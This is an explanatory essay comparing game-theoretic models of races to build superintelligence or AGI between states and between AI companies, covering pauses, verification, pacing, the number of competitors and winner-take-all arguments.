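*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) presents a more detailed model of two states deciding whether to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all economically relevant tasks. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

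In this model, a pause is a slower contest that either state can still win. Each state has the same chance of winning if both pause as it does if both race. If only one races, its chance rises, but not to 100%. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth between 0 and 1, depending on the size of the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

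Four outcomes are possible, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

* In Safe Harmony, C is so high that both states pause.
* In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the stag hunt.
* In Preemption, both states race. This world includes the prisoner's dilemma.
* In Subversion, the state that is ahead pauses and the one behind races.

Technological uncertainty measures how much chance, rather than superior resources, decides who wins. For two equally capable states, the published formulas give the following boundaries.

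| Winner's advantage | Technological uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The Trust world lies between the two boundaries. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. More uncertainty also helps, because it makes sprinting ahead less likely to secure victory.

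The first model is a limiting case of this one. As uncertainty falls to zero, a state that races alone becomes sure to win. The first boundary then rises to 2.3, which describes the same catastrophe as a D of 5.7 times W, the level at which W/(W + D) equals 15%. The figures differ because C is measured down from a total defeat and D from the midpoint between victory and defeat. The second boundary rises without limit, so in the first model a state should never pause while its rival races. In the second model it sometimes should, because a state that pauses can still win.

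Symmetrical models miss subversion, in which the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses. Suppose the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice, the winner's advantage is 1, and uncertainty is 0.1. By racing while the frontrunner pauses, the laggard raises its own chance from 12% to about 38%. This happens if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and the state that cares most about safety is then the one that already expects to win.

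In this model, both states must prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, because a pause removes the danger without changing either state's odds. Deadlock is therefore impossible. Roussel and colleagues also assume that the game ends when one state succeeds, but they acknowledge that the loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would change both the risk and the states' choices.

### RAND's models

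Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have published two game-theoretic papers on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. Exactly one of them develops AGI, and that country gets a payoff of A while the other gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the slower country develops it with probability x, where x is below one half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

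Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a "coordination game". For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.2, the expected gain is 18, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if c is less than 18. Despite their paper's title, they don't claim that the race must be a prisoner's dilemma. Their paper differs from the forum post mainly because they take no position on how large the danger is.

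Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose in every round until AGI arrives. Call the chance that it does not arrive in a given round n. Each such round brings ordinary returns from existing AI, which are R for a country when both keep to the baseline and T for one that accelerates alone. If g is the net gain from accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, then a mutual baseline is stable when

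(1 − n)g < n(R − T).

If g is 2 and R − T is 1, the countries can keep to the baseline when n is more than two thirds. Without the wait for AGI they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, but the wait is long enough for the baseline's better ordinary returns to outweigh the temptation to accelerate. This requires acceleration to give worse returns in the meantime, for instance because a crash programme draws money away from useful products. If acceleration gives better returns, waiting makes cooperation harder. Punishing a country that accelerates can also help, but only if AGI is unlikely to arrive before the punishment. In the model, acceleration does not bring AGI sooner. Many people would expect it to, and an earlier arrival would leave less time for the baseline's better returns to add up and for punishment to take effect.

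Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. Decisive new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. Cooperation can become possible when Root adds cumulative risks from misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. Repeated play helps cooperation in Abraham and colleagues' model but not in Root's, so the familiar result that it encourages cooperation is not a safe guide to AI.

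### Perceived risk

Governments act on their own estimate of p, which may be far from the truth. If the real risk is 20% but both governments think it is 5%, they see a prisoner's dilemma and race. The forecasts that Roussel and colleagues use to justify their figure of 15% show how easily this could happen. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of the more than 2,700 researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to very bad outcomes of some kind. With W at 10 and D at 90, an estimate of 5% gives a prisoner's dilemma and an estimate of 10% puts a government on the threshold.

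Disagreement between the governments can be as harmful as a shared mistake. Suppose North thinks the risk is 5% and South thinks it is 20%, and each knows the other's opinion. North races whatever South does. South would have kept to a mutual pause, but it knows that North will race, so it races too and ends up with −18 by its own estimate. An agreement that relies only on self-interest therefore works only if even the more optimistic government puts the risk above the threshold.

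Each government may also trust its own engineers more than its rival's. If North thinks its own programme carries a 5% risk and South's carries a 20% risk, North will race even if South pauses. South will do the same if it believes the reverse. Each would then describe the other's programme as too dangerous to continue. Roberts and Davidai found that zero-sum beliefs can be similarly one-sided, though they did not study estimates of risk.

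Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks alike, and leave differing perceptions to future work. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly perceive a loss of control as costly. They point to open letters by scientists, American opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and the AI safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that any government now thinks a catastrophe would outweigh the prize. They also omit contrary evidence, such as the White House's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*. They concede that competition still dominates, and say only that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than most people assume.

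### Verifying a pause

Each country has to know whether the other is keeping its promise, but verification serves a different purpose in each game. In the stag hunt, it reassures each country that the other will pause. At a risk of 20%, North wants to pause if South does, so inspections only have to make North more than 44% sure that South will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work, and that enforcement might be unnecessary between rational states. The second conclusion holds only if both states are in the stag hunt and know it, since a rational state in a prisoner's dilemma would cheat.

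In the prisoner's dilemma, verification has to deter cheating. At a risk of 5%, North gains 5 if it cheats undetected, but gets −4.5 if South detects the cheating in time to join the race on equal terms. North therefore does worse on average by cheating if the chance of timely detection is above about 53%. A head start would make cheating more attractive, because North would still have better than even odds of winning the race after South found out.

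The possibility that South will respond also changes North's original choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and objects to it, partly because one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race. Suppose that South can see what North does, races if North races, and pauses with a probability of 90% if North pauses. At a risk of 5%, North's expected payoff is −4.5 from racing and −1.4 from pausing. Racing is a dominant strategy only if South's choice is independent of North's, which in practice means that South cannot see what North is doing or cannot react in time.

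Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance also tends to reveal military secrets, which gives states a reason to refuse it. The problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout the economy and whose military and civilian versions look alike. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban limited to superintelligence, because building it would require the largest data centres, which other countries can observe from outside, and because it does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it.

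Abraham and colleagues are more cautious than Katzke and Futerman. They think that even countries with a common interest in slowing down will do so only if they have robust ways to share information and verify each other's commitments. The two groups differ partly over how much confidence countries need in each other and partly over how easily a country could hide a project. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their case would weaken if developers learned to train a superintelligence across many scattered sites, or with much less computing power. If such methods lowered each country's confidence in the other from 60% to 40%, a pause at a risk of 20% would collapse, even though neither country had cheated and both still preferred the pause.

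## Competition between AI companies for market share and profit

Companies that sell AI models compete for market share. Shares always add up to 100%, so its rivals' combined share falls by as much as one company's share rises, and companies that cared only about share would be playing a constant-sum game. Total revenue and total profit are not fixed. Customers can spend more on AI this year than last, and a bad enough disaster would wipe out every company's profits at once.

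### Two companies that both grew

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic show how far these quantities can diverge. The table gives their 2026 revenues in billions of dollars. OpenAI's figures come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Anthropic's are calculated from its total for the nine months and the growth rates in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

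| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Together | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 4.7 | 10.4 | 55% |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 37% |
| Third quarter | 10.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 37% |

OpenAI's share fell by 18 percentage points between the first quarter and the third, while its revenue rose by 75%. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) combines the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic so that Anthropic's overtaking of OpenAI does not distort the trend. By this measure, annualised revenue (recent sales extrapolated to a year) rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and late August.

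The shares are only approximate. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), Anthropic counts the full value of certain sales through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own part of some partner sales. OpenAI's figures also come from unnamed people, not published accounts. Although both companies grew, they may still have harmed each other, since OpenAI might have grown faster if Anthropic's models had been worse.

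OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, and Anthropic lost $567 million. Together the two companies lost about $11.5 billion in the third quarter, their best for sales. OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively, and the investor Dan Niles, quoted by Asianet Newsable, thinks price competition is growing and margins are falling at both companies. OpenAI's operating loss did shrink relative to revenue, however, from about 150% in the second quarter to 109% in the third. A price war can raise one company's market share while lowering the profits of both, with the lost profit going to customers as lower prices.

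A company's market share depends on what is counted. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, prefers to count tokens, the fragments of text that models process and that companies charge for. He says OpenAI is gaining share of tokens because it charges less for them. Khosla has a financial stake in OpenAI, but he is right that a company with low prices can lead in tokens while a rival leads in revenue.

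### Trading safety for speed

Companies can also compete by taking risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early formal model of this, which economists still build on. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

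A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s·e to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the loss when s·e/µ = 1/n, so

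s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lower s. A larger µ raises it, because when skill matters more, cutting corners gains less.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the risk when each team knows its own capability and when all teams know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1, meaning a team could make up for the largest possible gap in capability by dropping all precautions.

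| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Information raises the risk because teams can use it to decide when to cut back on safety. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning safely, and a leader with a close second must give up safety to stay in front. But the table also shows that the race can be safer when every team knows everything than when each team knows only its own position.

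Adding teams to the race can reduce the risk. If µ is 5, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins when there are five.

Teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real companies watch and respond to each other for years, which gives them a reason for restraint that the model leaves out.

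### When two companies would rather slow down

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote it after Amodei's September 2026 call for companies to "pace the frontier".

In this model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents progress in making AI safe, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while both companies' capabilities are at or below the threshold. When the leader's capability is above it, both companies face a hazard rate λ, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

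Until then, a company with capability A whose rival has capability B earns a profit of

e^(αA − βB).

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. They assume that α is larger than β, so equal progress raises both companies' profits. A company paces when it advances at speed g, the same speed as the threshold.

Suppose the companies are level, both exactly on the threshold, and each earning a profit of 1. Let the hazard be a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. If both pace, each has advanced by gt at time t, so their profits grow at rate g(α − β). With future profits discounted at rate r, the stream is worth

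1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, profits grow at the full rate α − β, but the companies may not survive to collect them. A constant hazard reduces the value of future profits just as a higher discount rate would, so the stream is worth

1/(r + λ − (α − β)).

Pacing is worth more when its denominator is smaller, which comes to

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth rate that the companies give up by pacing, and they prefer to slow down together when the hazard exceeds it. The discount rate no longer appears in the condition, so when the hazard is constant, patient and impatient companies have the same threshold.

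Fudenberg and Koh illustrate their model with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, which puts the threshold hazard at 0.5. Two racing companies then multiply their profits by about 2.7 in one unit of time. If that unit is a year, a hazard of 0.5 means a 39% chance of disaster within the year, and the companies would be content to race at any lower hazard. They accept this much risk because they would lose only their future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that also cared about the harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace.

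| Hazard | Value if both pace | Value if both race | What can be stable | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing | Any |

(The last column concerns hidden capabilities, which come below.)

When the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), as it is at 0.3, a company that races gets at least the racing value whatever its rival does, so no promise to pace will hold.

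Racing stops being stable only when the hazard reaches a second, higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 1 in the example. A company slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens can keep the risk at zero by pacing until the rival catches up, because the danger depends only on the leader's capability. But the rival's progress hurts the leader either way, so by pacing the leader gives up its own growth, (1 − g)α, which is more than the net growth the two would give up if both paced. If the hazard is below (1 − g)α, the leader does better by continuing to race.

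Between the two cutoffs, the companies are in much the same position as the hunters in a stag hunt. They would be better off if both paced, but both pacing and both racing can last. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once. The difference is small, but it is enough to keep a selfish company racing.

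The middle region, where the companies would prefer to pace together but racing is still stable, is (1 − g)β wide, so it exists only because a rival's progress hurts. If β were 1.9 instead of 1, racing together would bring almost no net growth, and the companies would prefer to pace together at any hazard above 0.05. Racing would still be stable up to a hazard of 1, as it is when β is 1. When each company's progress mostly cancels out the other's, the two have more to gain from slowing down together, but there is also a wider range of hazards at which they may fail to do so.

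Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because the companies lose less by keeping to its pace. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the higher one from 1 to 0.4. If safety starts far behind, the leader races on even in the equilibrium that would otherwise lead to pacing, because existing systems above the threshold remain dangerous during a pause.

Fudenberg and Koh's model omits direct development costs. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A company with commitments worth eleven times its annualised revenue may find it harder to give up growth than a company in the model would.

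### What a rival cannot see

Companies use their newest models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model by assuming that a new capability earns profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a fixed delay. Each company paces as long as it sees the other pacing, and races forever once it sees that the other has raced. A company that cheats therefore builds a lead during the delay and keeps it after the rival responds.

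The last column of the table above applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula with a constant hazard. If a unit of time is a year, companies can sustain pacing at a hazard of 0.6 if racing is detected within about a month, and at 0.9 if it is detected within about seven months. At 1.2 the delay no longer matters, because a company would rather not race even if it could do so undetected. Racing remains an equilibrium at every delay, so openness makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as the research organisation METR work inside them.

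In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies cannot restart once they have stopped. When monitoring is very noisy, a company that stops cannot expect its rival to notice in time and stop too, so racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. When companies have little trust that their rivals are rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, racing until disaster and stopping immediately are both possible.

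Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it makes restraint easier. The findings differ because companies in a one-time contest can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas companies in a continuing contest can also make their own restraint depend on what they see their rivals do. Outside evaluators are therefore more likely to help if companies learn of a rival's acceleration early enough to respond.

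### How much the contest explains

AI companies have two reasons to move faster than is best for them as a group. Being first may win customers from rivals, and a company that takes a risk bears only part of the harm if things go wrong. Gan (2026) tries to measure these two effects separately in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The prize for being first goes to one company or another however fast they all move, so competition for it is zero-sum, like competition for market share. All the companies share the risk of losing everything.

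In Gan's model, three companies going through a takeoff each decide how much of their computing power to devote to research into more capable models. The takeoff is the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the stakes of all three. The model does not include the number of customers or the price they pay.

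| Case | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each company counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| One rule for all, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

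The 37 months follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates. Companies that spend 0.06% on research still finish because their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. The common rule is the one that would maximise the three companies' joint value.

Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the risk that a company ignores. With three companies, each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Under the common rule, companies accept another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to offset the loss from waiting. Racing companies accept it only if it lowers the hazard by at least 8.3 points. The externality accounts for 0.5 points of the difference, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5.

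The shares look different when measured by how much each reason adds to the chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule's 6%. Removing the externality first lowers the chance to 33%, and the contest then explains only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the danger gives every private benefit of speed, including the prize, three times its proper weight against the danger. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap and the externality 35%.

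As Gan says, these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real companies' behavior. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would use 50% of their computing power for research. This method attributes to the contest whatever impatience and the externality cannot explain, so the model cannot be used to test whether something else is responsible.

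The split also depends heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44% and the externality accounts for more. Below about 12%, no contest is needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the externality alone would make companies race at least that fast. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but the comparison is loose because those surveys do not ask about a full-speed takeoff. Still, companies that believed such a figure would have a reason to race even if speed won them no customers.

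Restraint by one company achieves much less than a rule for all. If one of the three adopts the 0.06% share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57%. Requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% also achieves less than it might seem to. Each company responds to the lower danger by putting 75% into research, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. For the same reason, the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, would not slow the race in this model.

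Gan's most unusual result is that companies would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings immediately. No company could get ahead, and each company's research would advance the whole industry's frontier, so both reasons for haste would disappear. In practice, companies publish with delays and keep some findings private. Publishing would also inform foreign competitors, whom the model leaves out.

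### The number of companies

In Gan's model, the takeoff lasts almost 28 months with two companies instead of three, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four or five companies, it lasts under 15 months and the chance is 81%. Each additional company gives the others another rival to take the prize from, and each company takes a smaller share of the danger into account.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed amount of resources among more companies shifts some of it from safety to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster. Once there are more than a critical number of companies, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a company that stayed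 out would still suffer the catastrophe, so it may as well try to win (UChicago Harris, 2026). Likewise, each country in the earlier payoff table races at a 20% risk because pausing alone is worse.

The critical number of companies also determines whether limits on computing power help. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. Above the critical number, they also raise the chance of disaster, but below it they can lower that chance, because companies use part of them for safety. A government that restricted computing power in a market with few companies might make the race slower but more dangerous.

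Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about individual commitments. They expect that if one company can convincingly promise to move carefully, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, competitors slow down if the winner's prize is large compared with what every surviving company keeps, but if the prize is small, a little restraint by one company makes the others speed up. A company's safety pledge could therefore help or backfire depending on how much of the market the winner gets.

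### Who gains from a slowdown

Two petrol stations on the same road would both make more money if neither cut its prices, but each cuts them to attract the other's customers. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but drivers benefit from the lower prices, and competition law forbids the owners from agreeing not to cut them. So the fact that two companies would both gain by cooperating is not enough to show that they should be allowed to. Agreements to slow down AI might protect the public or the companies' profits from competition.

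Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz as critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Research on racing gives this worry some support, because races with fewer companies are safer in both Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and established companies would also want fewer competitors. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may call for common rules to relieve the competitive pressure on themselves as well as to serve the public. Support from the leading companies is therefore weak evidence that a rule serves the public.

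A better test is whether a slowdown would benefit the companies even without any danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's example it would not, since without a hazard racing is worth 0.5 to each company and pacing 0.4. But this result depends on the assumption that a company's own progress helps it more than its rival's progress hurts it. If the rival's progress mattered more (α = 1 and β = 2), because every improvement led to a price war that passed the benefits to customers, pacing would be worth 0.29 and racing 0.25 even without a hazard. The companies would then want to slow down to protect their profits. OpenAI's price cuts in 2026 make this possibility harder to dismiss, although both companies' revenues grew quickly and OpenAI's losses shrank as a share of its revenue.

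Customers could lose from slower progress or from a catastrophe. Under Gan's common rule, they would wait 51 months longer for the most capable systems. In the meantime, they would get about 95% of the companies' computing power instead of 45%, because hardly any would go into research. Gan does not model prices or demand, so he cannot say whether customers would be better off on balance. If the rule really cut the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 6%, the delay would be a small loss by comparison, but if the chance was 1% to begin with, customers might reasonably prefer the faster products.

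American law already allows some cooperation between competitors. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures and work on common standards by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Gan thinks his model supports treating agreements about the pace of research or safety standards differently from agreements about prices or output, but he does not claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. Inspections would also need care, because companies that know each other's research plans could find it easier to coordinate in other ways. An outside evaluator that reported only how far each company had advanced would reveal less.

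Some ways of slowing AI development need not protect the leading companies from competition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a public competitor that puts safety first can make private companies more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the company that is behind races until it catches up, and only then do both keep to the pace of safety. A rule modelled on this would restrain whichever company is ahead, whereas freezing every company's research at its present level would preserve the leader's advantage.

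## The argument that the winner takes everything

A company that falls behind in AI loses customers. Some people think that a country that falls behind could lose its independence, because the first country to build superintelligence would be able to dominate all the others. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this case in June 2024, two months after leaving OpenAI, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. The argument has four premises:

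* Superintelligence brings a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.
* The country that builds it first keeps that advantage.
* Losing the race is about as bad for a country as a shared catastrophe.
* The rival will not stop.

Even if all four are true, the race is not strictly competitive, because both countries would still prefer a mutual pause to a catastrophe. But if one country will not stop, a mutual pause is impossible, and the other may do best to act as if the race were strictly competitive.

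### Aschenbrenner's case

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War. The American-led coalition had no more troops or tanks than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A one-year lead would then equal more than ten years at the old pace, so a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

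Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage would be decisive even against a country that has them. Better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could disable its weapons, and missile defences could stop any missiles that were left. If AI systems improved their successors quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be sufficient.

Leopold Aschenbrenner fears defeat because a dictator with superintelligence could replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, ending coups and revolts. He admits he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. In 2024 he did not claim that China was already racing, but he expected it to "wake up" once the stakes became clear, then build power plants and data centres faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because a government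 that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that a few months' lead could decide the race, and a country that broke the treaty might win before anyone could respond.

Aschenbrenner takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously and thinks it is greatest in a close race. A country two years ahead can spend six months on safety and still be in front, which a country two months ahead cannot do. He therefore wants the democracies to build a long lead, spend part of it on safety and use their position to impose rules on everyone else.

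Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund, which manages over $1.5 billion according to a course page at Aalborg University. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach reviewed Aschenbrenner's forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security around AI, but commercial deals and looser export controls followed. The premise that rivals will not stop is also a political forecast.

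### Why a larger catastrophe might deter nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turned the argument into a model. Two countries are close to building AGI, and either can deploy it first at a cost of I. With probability π the AI is safe and gives its owner a prize of V, while the other country gets nothing. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each country D. The country that deploys first can expect

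πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the country that lets its rival go first can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a country compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose that the AI is 80% likely to be safe, the prize is 20 and deployment costs 10:

| Cost of a catastrophe | Go first | Let the rival go first | Nobody deploys |
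|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | −12 | −18 | 0 |
| 900 | −174 | −180 | 0 |

Going first is better by 6 in every row. In the last two rows, both countries would be better off if nobody deployed, but neither expects the other to hold back. Tan calls this the "suicide region". A larger catastrophe makes the region wider, because it raises the prize needed to justify deployment without reducing the incentive to go first.

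Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides not to launch a nuclear first strike avoids the war it would have started, so the harm from that war is a reason not to strike. In the AI model, a country that decides not to deploy its AI still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's AI goes wrong.

Tan also concludes that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. But his formula still depends on the probability of a catastrophe, though not on its size, because an AI that fails is worth nothing to its owner. So with the numbers above, a country would stop wanting to go first if an accident convinced it that the AI was less than 50% likely to be safe. If the prize were 1,000 instead of 20, the country's estimate would have to fall below 1%.

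The shared loss cancels only if a country's choice does not affect the danger. The model assumes that if the country does not deploy, its rival will, and that the rival's AI will be exactly as safe. The model allows safety to improve with research time, but it compares the two countries' payoffs at a single moment, so waiting does not make the AI safer in that comparison.

Suppose instead that the rival's AI would be 90% safe if the rival took its time, and that a country rushing to be first would deploy one that is 80% safe. Going first is then better by 6 − 0.1D, where D is the harm from a catastrophe, so waiting is better if D is above 60. If rushing lowered safety by only one percentage point, waiting would be better if D were above 600. As long as racing adds some danger, a large enough catastrophe would outweigh the prize.

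The cancelling can also fail in the other direction. A country that thinks its own AI is 80% safe and its rival's 70% safe gains 6 + 0.1D by going first, so a worse catastrophe gives it more reason to hurry. Tan thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified their own acceleration this way.

Abraham and colleagues found that a mutual pause can be stable if the danger is large enough. Tan attributes the difference between their result and his to timing. In their model, countries choose before the race begins, while in his they are already racing and expect each other to continue. His model therefore describes what a country would do after it had lost hope that its rival would pause, and does not show that it should lose hope.

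Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He would rather have the winner share the prize. If the loser receives a share S of it, the advantage of going first is (1 − 2S)πV − I, so an equal split removes the reason to hurry. With a catastrophe that causes a loss of 90, a share of about 39% would be enough to make each country wait until deployment benefits them jointly. But a country that could dominate every other could also refuse to pay. Prize-sharing is more credible when the winner's advantage is less than decisive, but it is also less necessary then. Tan also suggests that countries post a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy AI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the loss from the catastrophe, which he concedes nobody could afford.

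### Does racing add danger?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes AI more dangerous. Much safety research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, helps a developer decide when to stop, which is of little use if stopping would mean losing the race. Racing also leaves less time for research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it.

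Advocates of racing reply that researchers need powerful models to study, and will increasingly use them as assistants, so slower development would slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that safety also depends on laws, treaties and public institutions, which AI cannot speed up in the same way. The owners of an AI that does what they want could still use it to seize power, provoke a preventive war or gradually take over people's decisions.

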